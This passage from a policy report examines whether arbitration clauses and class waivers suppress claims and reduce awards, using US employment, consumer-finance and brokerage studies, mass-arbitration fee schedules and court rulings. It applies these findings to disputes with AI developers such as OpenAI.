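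The gap is too big for employers' good conduct alone to explain. To account for the middle row, employers with clauses would need to have at least 95% fewer grievances per worker than employers without them. Even the top row, which leaves out state courts, would require about 60% fewer. A plausible difference of 20% or 30% would barely change the table.

The 2016 figures are also old, and the total has probably risen since. Malin noted in 2018 that lawyers had begun to file hundreds or thousands of individual arbitrations at once against a single employer.

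A drop on this scale would remove almost all of what a company expects to pay for causing harm. In the earlier example, an AI system cost 1,000 people $1,000 each, and the company expected to pay $50 per harm when 50 people claimed. If a clause cut claims from 50 to two, the company would expect to pay $2 per harm.

### The same dispute in two forums

A comparison between employers can never fully separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the employer, but an experiment can keep the dispute the same and change only the forum. Farshad Ghodoosi and Monica Sharif, of California State University, ran a series of such experiments for their 2023 article *Arbitration Effect*. Participants were less likely to pursue a claim in arbitration than in court, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds consumers are less likely to bring arbitration claims*.

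Ghodoosi and Sharif then tried to close the gap with information. They told participants about the advantages that the Supreme Court attributes to arbitration, and about win rates and class actions. They also told participants about their peers' experience of arbitration. None of this removed the reluctance.

Participants showed no such reluctance when agreeing to the contract. Orit Gan explains in a review for Jotwell that they were not eager to opt out, even when told that arbitration meant giving up the right to go to court. They also did not think worse of companies that used the clauses. OpenAI's opt-out window opens at this stage, when participants saw little reason to object.

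The experiments are good evidence that arbitration puts people off, but poor evidence of how many real claims it prevents, because participants have not lost a job or been wrongly billed and have no lawyer advising them. According to Public Citizen's *Study reports consumers find courts fairer than arbitration*, an earlier study by the same pair found that consumers regard courts as more just than arbitration, which may explain their reluctance. If people care about the fairness of the process as well as their chance of winning, better information about win rates would not reassure them.

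### Consumer finance, where few people claim alone

An arbitration clause can deter people from making claims only if they know about it. In 2010 Congress told the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to study arbitration clauses in financial contracts. The CFPB's *Arbitration Study* (2015) included a telephone survey of 1,007 credit-card holders. Fewer than 7% of those with an arbitration clause said they could not sue their card company in court, and 57% thought they could join a class action. Only one person with a right to opt out remembered being offered the choice. Most customers would presumably learn about the clause from a lawyer, or from the company after they had sued.

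Few of the cardholders would consider legal action. The CFPB asked them what they would do if the company refused to remove a fee they knew was wrong. About 57% said they would cancel the card. Only 1.4% would seek legal advice, and another 0.7% said they would consider legal proceedings but didn't mention a lawyer. Another 1.7% would accept the charge.

Actual filings were just as rare:

| Route | What the CFPB counted | Number |
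|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | AAA cases filed by consumers alone, in six markets, 2010–2012 | 411 a year |
| Arbitration over small sums | AAA cases in which a consumer claimed $1,000 or less, same markets | About 25 a year |
| Individual lawsuit | Federal suits by consumers in five of the markets, 2010–2012 | About 1,150 a year |
| Small claims court | Suits by consumers against large card issuers in areas with 85 million people, 2012 | Fewer than 870 |
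| Class action | People eligible for payment or other relief in federal settlements, 2008–2012 | About 32 million a year |

The markets included credit cards, bank accounts and payday loans. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) handled the vast majority of consumer finance arbitrations. Fewer than 400 consumers a year had a credit-card case before it, although as many as 80 million cardholders had an arbitration clause. That is fewer than one cardholder in 200,000.

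These figures show that almost everyone who receives anything in this market does so as a member of a group. They do not show that arbitration clauses suppress individual consumer claims, because consumers rarely sued on their own either. Card issuers also invoked their clauses far more often in class actions than in individual suits. The CFPB examined 140 individual suits against issuers with arbitration clauses, and the issuers tried to move only eight of them to arbitration. In 40 class actions against such issuers, they tried about two-thirds of the time.

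The CFPB analysed 419 settlements from the class actions, worth $2.7 billion over five years. This total includes cash, benefits in kind and legal costs, and about 18% of it went on lawyers' fees and expenses. The settlements covered at least 160 million people, excluding one case that covered another 190 million. By the time the case records ended, 34 million people had received or were due $1.1 billion in cash, or about $32 each.

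In July 2017 the CFPB issued a rule to stop financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress overturned it, and the president signed the repeal on 1 November, according to the CFPB.

### What the critics got right

Nine days before the repeal, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Limiting Consumer Choice, Expanding Costly Litigation* (2017) objected that the arbitration analysis in the CFPB study behind the rule examined arbitrators' awards and ignored settlements. Of the 1,060 arbitrations filed in 2010 and 2011, arbitrators decided 341, while 608 ended in a settlement or in a way consistent with one. Johnston and Zywicki's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Arbitration Study* (2015), written with funding from the free-market Mercatus Center, had already made the same objection.

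Awards alone are weak evidence of how a typical arbitration ends, because they leave out settlements. But the missing settlements cannot account for the difference in scale between arbitration and class settlements. If the company had paid $27,000, the average amount consumers claimed, in all 608 cases, the total would be $16.4 million over two years, or about $8 million a year. Class settlements paid members $220 million a year in cash.

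The Treasury also argued that class actions help few people. Only 13% of the class suits ended in relief for the whole class, and on average only 4% of people who had to apply for their share did so. The plaintiffs' lawyers collected over $1 million in the average case. The CFPB's *Analysis by Department of the Treasury of the Arbitration Rule* (2017) replied that 24 million people had received $709 million without having to apply. It put legal fees at about $10 for every $32 that reached consumers, and argued that class actions exist to collect sums too small for anyone to pursue alone. The share of people who applied rises from 4% to 11% if the case with 190 million members is excluded.

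Johnston and Zywicki's better argument against the $2.7 billion total was that many of the settlements were probably with debt collectors, which normally cannot invoke the arbitration clause in a contract between a customer and a bank. A ban on class waivers would not affect those cases, so the total overstates what clauses can block. They also argued that a few very large settlements dominate the averages. They reported that in suits over unwanted telephone calls, typically only about 5% of class members receive anything, and the lawyers' fees are almost as large as the payments.

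They argue that banks refund everyone else's disputed fees to avoid losing customers, citing complaint records supplied by one bank, IBC. This is plausible and fits the survey, in which most people would rather change cards than sue. But a bank without an arbitration clause has the same reason to keep its customers happy, so refunds do not make up for the loss of class actions. Refunds also go only to people who notice the fee and complain.

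### Do customers get lower prices in return?

Companies defend arbitration clauses partly by arguing that lower legal costs mean lower prices. The CFPB was able to test this because four large banks agreed to temporarily drop the clauses from their credit-card contracts under a 2009 settlement in an antitrust case, *Ross v. Bank of America*. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in the cost of credit at banks that dropped their clauses with the change at banks that did not alter theirs. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. The CFPB found no statistically significant rise in prices and no evidence that the banks that dropped their clauses reduced lending.

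In 2017 another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published *Probable Cost to Consumers Resulting from the CFPB's Final Rule*, a reanalysis of the data. It estimated an 88% chance that removing the clauses raises the cost of credit, and a 56% chance of a rise of 3% or more. A law firm's blog post, Consumer Finance Monitor's *In a stunning rebuke to CFPB* (2017), presented this as a refutation.

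The two regulators' results are closer than that title suggests. The OCC's central estimate was a rise of 3.43%. If the uncertainty around it follows a normal curve, an 88% chance of a rise implies a standard error of about 2.9 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2% to +9%. That range includes zero, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that welcomed the OCC's finding, concedes in its *Bank Regulator Report* that the result is not statistically significant. The OCC's figures are therefore too imprecise to establish a price rise, although, as the Treasury observed, the CFPB's test was also too imprecise to rule out a large one.

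The estimate also looks too large for its supposed cause. Cordray (2017), the CFPB's director, wrote that if companies passed on the entire cost of the rule, customers would pay about one dollar a year per account. The Treasury describes the OCC's figures in percentage points, which would mean that a customer with a $1,000 balance pays about $34 more a year. The CFPB's cost estimate omits class actions in state courts, but those would have to be extremely expensive to account for the difference. Chance, or some other difference between the two groups of banks, is a more likely explanation. On this evidence, customers probably do not get a noticeable discount for giving up class actions.

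### Why people do not file

In consumer finance, people file few claims mostly because the stakes are small. The CFPB thought that people did have disputes with their banks, but that the typical injury was too small to be worth the time of pursuing it. Many complaints about AI subscriptions are just as small, such as Devin Rose's complaint about over $90 in charges from xAI.

Someone who was unfairly dismissed or harassed may have lost a year's pay, so small stakes cannot explain why these claims are missing. Lawyers' reluctance to take the cases matters more. Colvin and Gough (2014), in *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation*, surveyed 1,256 lawyers who represent employees and found that an arbitration clause makes them less likely to take a case. Estlund reports that experienced lawyers accept only about a tenth of potential clients even without a clause, and that more than half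 say a clause tends to discourage them from taking a case.

Lawyers in these cases often take a share of whatever the client recovers, so a modest fall in a claim's value can leave the client without a lawyer. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer takes a third of the recovery and needs to expect at least $10,000 to cover the work. A claim with a 40% chance of winning $90,000 in court is worth $12,000 to the lawyer. If the same claim has a 30% chance of winning $80,000 in arbitration, it is worth $8,000, and the lawyer declines. Lawyers do expect less from arbitration, and several studies support that expectation, although researchers dispute the comparison with court.

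Arbitration was supposed to be simple enough to use without a lawyer, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *Arbitration Nation Data from Four Providers* (2022), which covers 40,775 cases filed between 2010 and 2016, describes arbitration as surprisingly affordable. According to its abstract, reproduced by the blog Disputing, most claimants at the leading providers pay no arbitration fees, but lawyers, not people representing themselves, have taken advantage of this.

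Unfair terms can deter claims even when no arbitrator would enforce them. Estlund points out that a lawyer who spots a doubtful term has to weigh the cost of challenging it, probably before the arbitrator, and may still have to arbitrate after winning that point. A lawyer would have to weigh the same things before challenging the $100 cap on liability in OpenAI's terms.

Secrecy probably reduces claims in two ways, though the evidence is less direct and no one has measured how many claims it prevents. People with the same problem, and lawyers looking for a pattern, can read the complaint that opens a lawsuit but seldom see the demand that opens an arbitration. Someone who lost money through a chatbot's error may therefore never learn that it gave hundreds of others the same answer, and so may never see it as anyone's fault. Secrecy also removes much of the threat of bad publicity, which makes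 a claim less valuable to a lawyer.

The most benign explanation is that companies settle good claims before anyone files. Estlund accepts that this explains part of the gap. In the early years, employers with arbitration clauses were also more likely to have internal grievance procedures. Colvin found that non-union workplaces with arbitration had grievance rates 68% higher than workplaces with only basic procedures. Companies that adopted clauses later, mainly to block group claims, may not have set up such procedures.

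Whether a company settles early also depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. A demand letter puts little pressure on a company that knows no lawyer will take the case to arbitration. Strong claims may well settle early, but probably for less than if the person could sue. Only the companies' own complaint records would show how many people settle and for how much, and no general rule requires companies to publish them.

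## Do people fare worse in arbitration than in court?

When a lawyer sends a company a demand letter, both sides have to guess how an arbitrator would decide the claim. Researchers have tried to improve on guessing by comparing arbitrators' awards with court judgments, mostly in American employment disputes. In the raw numbers, claimants do much better in court.

Colvin and Gough's *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* (2015) covers 2,802 awards from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) in cases that ended between 2003 and 2013. Employees won something in 19.1% of these cases. In federal court, they won 29.7% of the discrimination cases that reached a verdict between 1979 and 2013. That count, by the law professor Theodore Eisenberg, appears in *Evaluating Employment Arbitration* (2018) by Estreicher, Heise and Sherwyn. In state court, employees won 57% of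 trials on claims other than civil rights.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation* also compares the size of awards, in 2005 dollars. Its arbitration figures come from Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, which analysed AAA cases from 2003 to 2007. Its court figures come from an older study by Eisenberg and Hill.

| Forum | Employee won | Median award | Average per decided case, counting losses as zero |
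|---|---|---|---|
| AAA arbitration | 21.4% | $36,500 | $23,548 |
| Federal court, discrimination | 36.4% | $176,426 | $143,497 |
| State court, claims other than civil rights | 57% | $85,560 | $328,008 |

By the last measure, a decided federal case was worth six times as much to the employee as a decided arbitration, and a state case 14 times as much.

### How the same fairness can produce different win rates

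A selection effect can distort these comparisons, because the cases that reach one forum may differ from those that reach another. Suppose 100 workers have claims, 40 strong and 60 weak. At a hearing in either forum, a strong claim has a 70% chance of winning and a weak one has a 10% chance. Arbitrators hear all 100 claims, and 34 workers win. In court, the judge dismisses 50 of the weak claims before trial, and 29 of the remaining 50 workers win. The win rate is 34% in arbitration and 58% in court, even though arbitrators are no harsher and more workers win in arbitration.

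Selection can also hide a real gap. Suppose arbitrators are harsher, so that a strong claim has a 50% chance of winning in arbitration but still has a 70% chance in court. Lawyers therefore take only the 40 strong claims to arbitration, where they win 20. In court, they bring the 40 strong claims and 20 of the weak ones, and win 30 of the 60. The win rate is 50% in both forums, even though a worker with a strong claim is 20 percentage points less likely to win in arbitration.

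Estreicher and colleagues think selection makes arbitration look worse than it is. By their estimate, about 0.37% of the discrimination charges workers file with the responsible federal agency end in a court verdict. Lawyers pick the claims that are worth their time, which depends heavily on the client's wage. Unless the employer is clearly liable, a client needs to earn about $788 a week in 2017 dollars to attract a lawyer, and more than half of Black and Hispanic full-time workers earned less than that. Judges then dismiss many of the suits lawyers file. Arbitrators dismiss fewer cases, so more of the weak ones get a hearing.

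Win rates in arbitration vary with the claimant and the type of claim. Estreicher and colleagues cite research in which employees won 24.7% of arbitrations under clauses their employer had imposed, and 64.6% under contracts they had negotiated individually. The second group is mostly well-paid people with experienced lawyers, and their contracts often require the employer to justify a dismissal. A study by Lamare and Lipsky found that employees in financial services won 51% of discrimination arbitrations and about 64% of others, according to the Illinois News Bureau.

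### Counting the cases that judges dismiss

Katz, Kochan and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for dismissals in *Comparative Analysis of Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation*. They compared the American Arbitration Association's employment awards from 2019 and 2020 with federal employment cases from the same years, including those that ended on a motion before any trial or hearing.

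| Outcome, 2019–2020 | AAA arbitration | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Employee won at a hearing or trial | 152 of 488 (31%) | 164 of 414 (40%) |
| Employer won on an earlier motion | 323 | 14,240 |
| Employee won, as a share of all decided cases | 19% | 1% |

Among claims under the same federal laws, employees won 36% of arbitration hearings and 40% of trials, a difference that was not statistically significant.

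The 1% is a useful warning to anyone who expects a jury to hear their case, but it is a poor measure of what people get from suing, because 72% of the federal suits settled, as did 80% of the arbitrations. Katz and colleagues estimate that 8% of all federal suits settle after the judge has refused to dismiss them, probably on reasonable terms. They add this to the 1% and conclude that 9% is still far below arbitration's 19%. But the 8% is a share of all suits filed, while the 19% is a share of decided arbitrations. Arbitrators decide only about a fifth of the cases filed, so employees win an award in about 4% of them. On that basis employees do better in federal court, 8% to 4%, though this doesn't count any good settlements in arbitration.

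The courts and the AAA don't record settlement amounts. The best evidence comes from *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation*, Colvin and Gough's survey of employees' lawyers. About 23% of the lawyers' arbitration settlements were above $100,000, compared with 43% in federal court and 38% in state court.

The same survey is also the most direct attempt to compare similar cases. Each lawyer described their most recent discrimination case decided in each forum. Employees won 46% of the arbitrations and 62% of the court cases. Those who won received a median of $174,000 in arbitration and $225,000 in court, and on average 55% and 82% of what they had claimed. The cases looked similar, with a median claim of $250,000 in arbitration and $227,500 in court, employers of similar size, and almost equal ratings of merit from the lawyers. The gap in win rates was slightly wider in cases where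 the employer had not asked for an early dismissal, so judges' early dismissal of weak cases does not explain it.

Lawyers also reported accepting 11% of potential clients who had an arbitration clause and 19% of those who could sue. If they are more selective about arbitration cases, those cases should be stronger than their court cases, and the true gap between arbitration and court would be larger than they reported. But these lawyers disliked arbitration and were describing their own cases, and an endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, paid for the research. The research foundation of the National Academy of Arbitrators paid for Katz and colleagues' 2023 study. Both studies' results are probably roughly right for the cases they cover. For an employee who has a lawyer and a good claim, arbitration looks moderately worse than court.

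### What the awards leave out

Much of the difference in awards comes from a few kinds of damages. Katz, Maltby and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Damages in Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation*, read every employee win they could find from 2023 and 2024 at the American Arbitration Association and in federal court. The median award for lost pay was $54,000 in arbitration and $150,000 in court. They found no case in either forum where the winner got less than full back pay, so they attribute the gap to smaller claims in arbitration. They concede, however, that the records often lack the detail needed to tell whether an award covered the whole loss.

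Arbitrators were less generous than courts with money beyond lost pay. Federal wage law normally doubles an award of unpaid wages unless the employer acted in good faith. Courts doubled the award for 85% of winners, and arbitrators for 59%. Where the law allowed damages for emotional distress, courts gave them to 90% of winners and arbitrators to 67%. The median award was $100,000 in court and $60,000 in arbitration. Courts awarded punitive damages in 70% of eligible cases, and arbitrators in 12%. However, only nine arbitrations were eligible, and Katz and colleagues warn against relying on the comparison.

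They estimate that about 70% of the employees who won in arbitration would have received the same amount in court, mostly because their claims allowed nothing beyond lost pay. The share could be quite different for AI claims. Someone seeking a subscription refund, as Devin Rose did, has little to lose from an arbitrator who awards only the money owed. Parents whose child hurt himself after talking to a chatbot are mainly seeking damages for suffering, and perhaps punitive damages. Arbitrators seem least generous with these damages, which are also the most likely to worry a developer.

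### Speed and cost

Arbitration's clearest advantage is speed. In Katz and colleagues' 2023 data, the median arbitration that went to a hearing took 14.8 months, and the median federal trial took 31. The difference was smaller for settled cases, which took 9.7 months in arbitration and 12 in court. Estreicher and colleagues point out that nobody has controlled for how complicated the cases were. The figures also start when a person files in the forum that finishes the case, so they leave out any time spent in court before a case moves to arbitration. Some lawyers in Colvin and Gough's survey learned of an arbitration clause only after suing, when the employer produced it. Of the lawyers surveyed, 38% thought the clauses slowed their cases down and 33% thought they sped them up. The Texas families who sued Character.AI also lost months because of an arbitration clause.

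The effect of cost is harder to judge. Katz and colleagues argue that arbitration lets people bring claims that are too small for court, because 58 of the 152 winners in their 2023 study received less than $40,000, roughly the smallest claim a lawyer will take. Some of those awards may have been small because arbitrators award too little, although in separate AAA data a quarter of employees asked for $36,000 or less. Even so, 58 winners in two years is few compared with the thousands of claims that Estlund estimated go missing each year.

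Drahozal (2011), in *Statement for the Record*, written for a US Senate hearing, gives a theoretical reason why customers might want an arbitration clause. A customer may sensibly give up the right to a jury trial for rare, large claims in return for a cheap way to pursue common, small ones. The two sides can agree to this trade only before a dispute arises, because afterwards either the customer will want a jury or the company will have no reason to arbitrate. The argument is sound, but customers gain only if they use arbitration, and hardly any consumers do.

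### Who wins consumer cases?

Critics of consumer arbitration used to point to lenders that won about 95% of their cases against customers. Drahozal compared debt collection cases in arbitration and in court, and found that creditors won 86.2% of individual AAA cases and 97.1% of those in a special AAA programme, but between 98.4% and 100% in the courts he studied. We therefore can't tell from a high win rate by itself whether arbitration is biased or fair, because many debtors never respond, and almost any decision-maker would then find for the lender.

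Consumer claims are a better guide to how an AI user might fare. An earlier study co-written by Drahozal found that consumers won something in 53.3% of the AAA cases they filed that ended in an award. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) examined 4,839 cases that consumers filed with the AAA between July 2009 and December 2013. Arbitrators issued awards in 1,407 of them, and consumers won at least $1 in 491 of those, or 35%. Because of arbitrators' fees, 39% of the people who went to an award ended up losing money.

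Most claimants at the leading providers now pay no fees, so fees are less of a problem. *Arbitration Nation*, Chandrasekher and Horton's (2019) study of 40,775 cases, found that in several settings, no other measured factor affected win rates as much as whether the claimant's lawyers had arbitrated before. Colvin and Gough's study of the 2,802 awards found that employees without a lawyer settled less often, won less often and received less. Experienced lawyers also choose better claims, so some of their advantage is a selection effect. Chandrasekher and Horton propose an "arbitration multiplier", a bounty for winning in arbitration, to attract more of these lawyers.

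Companies also benefit from the repeat-player effect, the advantage a party gains by appearing often before the same forum or arbitrators. Horton and Chandrasekher found that companies that often arbitrated won more and paid less than companies that appeared once. Colvin studied an earlier sample of employment awards and found that employees won 11.3% of cases in which the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once, and 21.2% of the others.

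Arbitrators may favour companies that could hire them again. But large companies also have more experienced lawyers and more at stake in each case, because the result may affect the next one. Drahozal adds that they are better at spotting strong claims and settling them, which leaves weak ones for the arbitrator. Ware (2018) argues in *The Centrist Case for Enforcing Adhesive Arbitration Agreements* that the fair comparison is between large companies' results in arbitration and their results in court, where they may have the same advantages. Estreicher and colleagues make the same point and know of no study that has tested it.

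These explanations fit the general repeat-player effect better than the cases where a company meets the same arbitrator again, because a company's lawyers and settlement habits should help it before every arbitrator. Estreicher and colleagues object that the 11.3% includes each pair's first meeting, when the arbitrator could not know that the company would return. But the pattern could arise without arbitrators changing how they rule, because a company that keeps records can choose the people who ruled for it last time.

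### How brokerage firms get friendlier arbitrators

In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Egan, Matvos and Seru tested this idea without comparing arbitration to court. They studied 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Almost every brokerage contract requires such disputes to go to arbitration under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so customers do not choose between arbitration and court.

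For each dispute, a FINRA computer draws names at random from a roster of more than 7,000 people. A claim above $100,000 usually goes to three arbitrators, with a list of ten candidates for each seat. Under the 2007 rules, each side could strike up to four names from each list. Both sides rank the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking gets the seat. Arbitrators earn $300 a session and nothing for being on the roster. Because the lists are random, customers with weak and strong claims are equally likely to be offered any particular arbitrator.

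Egan and colleagues first estimated how generous each arbitrator was, using the award as a share of the amount claimed:

**Share awarded = effect of the case's features + effect of the place + effect of the year + effect of the arbitrator + chance**

Arbitrators differed a lot in how much they awarded. One who was more industry-friendly by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, awarded customers 14 percentage points less of their claim, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

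Customers are at a disadvantage if they know less than firms about which arbitrators favour them. Suppose each side can strike four of ten candidates, numbered from 1, the friendliest to customers, to 10, the friendliest to the firm. If both sides know the order, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the customer strikes 7 to 10, and either 5 or 6 is chosen. If the customer strikes names at random, the remaining candidates all come from 5 to 10, and the firm ranks those nearest 10 highest. In the real data, industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones. In the 536 cases where Egan and colleagues could see the original lists, firms were better than customers at striking the arbitrators they disliked. The firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

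Besides choosing better from the list of arbitrators, firms benefit because arbitrators compete for work. In a model by Egan and colleagues, each arbitrator has a view of the fair award but can lean towards one side. Only firms notice this lean, so leaning towards them helps an arbitrator avoid being struck from the list, while leaning towards customers does not. Each arbitrator therefore has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others on the list. The whole pool shifts towards firms until arbitrators' reluctance to depart from what they think is fair outweighs the extra fees.

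Egan and colleagues fit the model to the data and estimate that choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by 8% of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. Of that, 60% (about $36,000) comes from firms being better than customers at striking unfavourable arbitrators from the list. The other 40% (about $24,000) comes from the whole pool leaning towards firms, which even a well-informed customer cannot avoid. In arbitration between unions and employers, both sides know the arbitrators' records, and competition to be chosen pushes arbitrators towards the middle.

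The 50% figure was measured, but the $60,000 figure comes from a model and depends on assumptions such as how little customers know. The claims were also large, averaging about $759,000, so $60,000 is about 8% of the average claim. On a $1,000 claim, 8% is $80, and a firm would hardly research arbitrators to save that unless it expected thousands of similar claims. The estimate does not show that a jury would have awarded more, but it does show that arbitration can be tilted toward firms even when no arbitrator is corrupt and the lists of arbitrators are random.

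### Who should decide AI claims?

A dispute between an AI developer and one of its users has the same imbalance. The developer may face hundreds of claims and can keep a file on every arbitrator, while the user will probably claim only once. The most direct remedy is for the tribunal to assign cases itself, by lot or by rota, so that arbitrators can't get more work by favouring the developer. Paying arbitrators a salary would also reduce their incentive to do so.

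Some reforms that seem to favor claimants would probably hurt them. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling arbitrators' fees would cut the average award by $45,000, because each appointment would be worth more and arbitrators would compete harder to please the firms. Letting each side strike more names would also lower awards, since only the firms know whom to strike. If claimants were as well informed as firms, both changes would help them.

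FINRA already posts its awards online, and customers still choose arbitrators badly, so publishing awards is not enough. A tribunal for AI claims could print each arbitrator's record next to their name on the list the parties choose from, where a person without a lawyer would see it. That should help claimants decide which arbitrators to strike from the list, and if enough claimants used the records, arbitrators would have less reason to favour developers.

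Companies may object that a tribunal friendlier to users would attract baseless claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that a low-merit claim under the FINRA system has an expected payoff of $2,150, which leaves little after the costs of arbitrating. They also found that a system tilted towards industry discourages good claims along with bad ones.

The organisation that runs the arbitration, like the arbitrators, can be tempted to favour the companies that bring it business. In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum, which handled many credit-card debt cases, stopped taking new consumer arbitrations to settle a fraud suit by Minnesota's attorney general. OpenAI's terms name the provider for its users' disputes, and a company that can name a provider can also replace it. Developers could pay for a tribunal without this problem if the law fixed both the provider and the fee, whatever the result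 of each case.

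## Can thousands of arbitrations filed together replace a class action?

A class waiver requires customers and workers to bring their claims individually, and around 2018 lawyers began filing these individual claims in bulk. In a mass arbitration, a law firm signs up hundreds or thousands of people with similar complaints, often through online advertising, and files a separate demand for each of them against the same company. Arbitration providers charge the company most of the fees in every case so that individuals can afford to claim. The company's bill therefore grows with each demand, however little the demand is worth.

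### What 10,000 small claims cost

Suppose an AI company overcharges 10,000 subscribers by $100 each, and its terms name the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The claims are worth $1 million in total. Under the AAA's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), the fees fall due in steps:

| Step | Company's fee | Company's total so far | Claimants' total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
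| The law firm files the claims | $8,125 for the whole group | $8,125 | $3,125 |
| The claims go ahead individually | $325 a case, falling to $100 after the first 3,000 | $1,375,000 | $775,000 |
| The AAA appoints arbitrators | $450 a case | $5,875,000 | $1,275,000 |
| The AAA schedules hearings | $600 a case | $11,875,000 | $1,275,000 |
| Arbitrators spend an hour on each case | $300 a case | $14,875,000 | $1,275,000 |

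The company could refund everyone for $1 million. Fighting every claim would cost almost 15 times as much, and even if the company won, it could not recover the fees unless an arbitrator found a claim patently frivolous or meant to harass. Even a company that expects to win therefore has a reason to settle. Just before the AAA appoints arbitrators, the company still faces at least $1,350 in fees per case, so it would save money by paying $500 to settle a $100 complaint.

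Claimants' fees limit the tactic. They average $127.50 a person by the time of a hearing, which is more than the overcharge. Some people pay nothing because their incomes are low, but a mass filing on this scale still needs a law firm or outside funder willing to risk several hundred thousand dollars in the hope of a settlement.

The law firm Goodwin (2024) calculated that a business facing 10,000 cases paid $15.375 million under the AAA's previous schedule to get as far as the appointment of arbitrators. The business now pays $5.875 million. Until the AAA changed its procedure in January 2024, the filing fees for every case were due before anyone could rule on whether the filings were proper, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024). Now the two sides pay $11,250 between them, and a "process arbitrator" hears objections to the filings before the larger fees are due. The company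 also pays the process arbitrator's hourly rate.

Filings with the AAA fell from about 280,000 in 2024 to just under 105,000 in 2025, according to the AAA's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* (June 2026). The new fees probably don't explain the drop, since they already applied in 2024. The number of separate mass arbitrations fell only from 92 to 88, and the AAA attributes the swings to a few very large filings.

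### Dropping the clause, or refusing to pay

Amazon removed arbitration from its consumer terms in 2021 after about 75,000 claims left it owing tens of millions of dollars in fees, as Horton recounts. TikTok followed in 2023, partly because it feared mass arbitration. Other companies kept their clauses and fought the claims. *Private Power Public Harm* (2025), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, lists tactics such as refusing to pay the fees, waiving arbitration, and suing the claimants or their lawyers.

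Companies that refuse to pay arbitration fees now face less risk in federal court. A judge had ordered Twitter, now X Corp., to pay more than $10 million in fees for arbitrations with its workers. In September 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the order in *Frazier v. X Corp.*, holding that arbitrators, not judges, decide who must pay. Four other appeals courts take the same view, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025), an article by lawyers who defend companies. But the AAA may decline future consumer cases from a business that doesn't pay, which would leave the business with an arbitration clause naming a provider that won't take its cases. National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), the provider in OpenAI's terms, can ask the other side to pay the missing share and try to recover it later, according to its *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026),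 though few people with a $100 claim would agree to that.

Arbitration providers can also merge the claims. When a law firm brought over 100,000 identical privacy claims against the entertainment company Starz, the potential filing fees exceeded $12 million. JAMS, another large provider, consolidated the claims into one arbitration. A claimant asked a court to order individual hearings and lost, in part because Starz's ban on class actions did not expressly rule out consolidation.

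### How far companies can rewrite the rules

Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, went furthest. In 2021 they were asking a judge to send ticket buyers to individual arbitration, and they expected a large number of claims if they won. According to *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, they became the first subscriber to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that marketed itself to businesses as protection against mass arbitration. New Era published its rules for mass claims later the same day. Eleven days after that, Ticketmaster changed its terms to send all disputes to New Era, including disputes over tickets people had already bought.

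New Era's rules grouped similar claims and tried three of them as test cases, or "bellwethers". The results bound everyone else in the group and anyone who joined later. The test cases were confidential, so a ticket buyer could lose because of a hearing they knew nothing about, while Live Nation had taken part in all three. New Era deleted the records after 60 days. Claimants had no right to obtain documents from Live Nation. Live Nation could appeal an injunction, but a claimant could not appeal the refusal of one.

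The court found the agreement unconscionable. It held, as a separate ground, that the Federal Arbitration Act does not override California's rule against class waivers in small consumer contracts when arbitration works this way. *Concepcion* had set that rule aside for ordinary one-to-one arbitration. A company that moves too far from the one-to-one model may therefore lose its class waiver as well as its arbitration clause.

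Courts have reached mixed results on milder schemes. The Ninth Circuit's *Pandolfi v. Aviagames, Inc* (2025), a non-precedential ruling about a mobile games company, struck down a clause that sent claims forward in batches. The judges reasoned that long delays could discourage players from claiming at all, and that only players would suffer them. In July 2025 a trial judge in California upheld a bellwether clause that let claimants opt out of arbitration once a mass filing began. In October another criticised a clause in the terms of HRB Digital, a tax-preparation company, because it gave claimants no way out of unreasonable delays. That case has reached the Ninth Circuit, where a retailers' litigation group and the US Chamber of Commerce are defending the clause, according to RLC's *Rios v. HRB Digital* (2026).

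In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit also limited claimants' ability to reuse wins in arbitration. Four travelling nurses and other clinicians had sued the staffing agency Aya Healthcare over pay, and a judge sent them to four arbitrators. Two found Aya's arbitration agreement unconscionable and two found it valid. A second judge then relied on the two awards against Aya to void its agreements with 255 other workers. *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc* reversed that decision, holding that the Federal Arbitration Act does not allow one person's arbitration to cancel another person's agreement. The ruling concerns only whether the agreements were valid, but its emphasis on individual hearings would make it harder to reuse a finding that, say, a chatbot's billing screen was misleading. Each of the 10,000 subscribers would have to prove the point again, and the company would have to pay for each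 arbitration.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI tries to avoid that bill with rules for the period before filing and for the filings themselves. A claimant starts the 60-day informal stage by submitting an online form, OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, that identifies the product and the category of dispute. During that stage, the legal time limit for claiming stops running, and either side can require the other to attend an individual settlement conference. A law firm with 10,000 clients would need 5,000 hours to attend a half-hour conference for each. OpenAI's staff would need just as long, so the company would probably demand conferences selectively.

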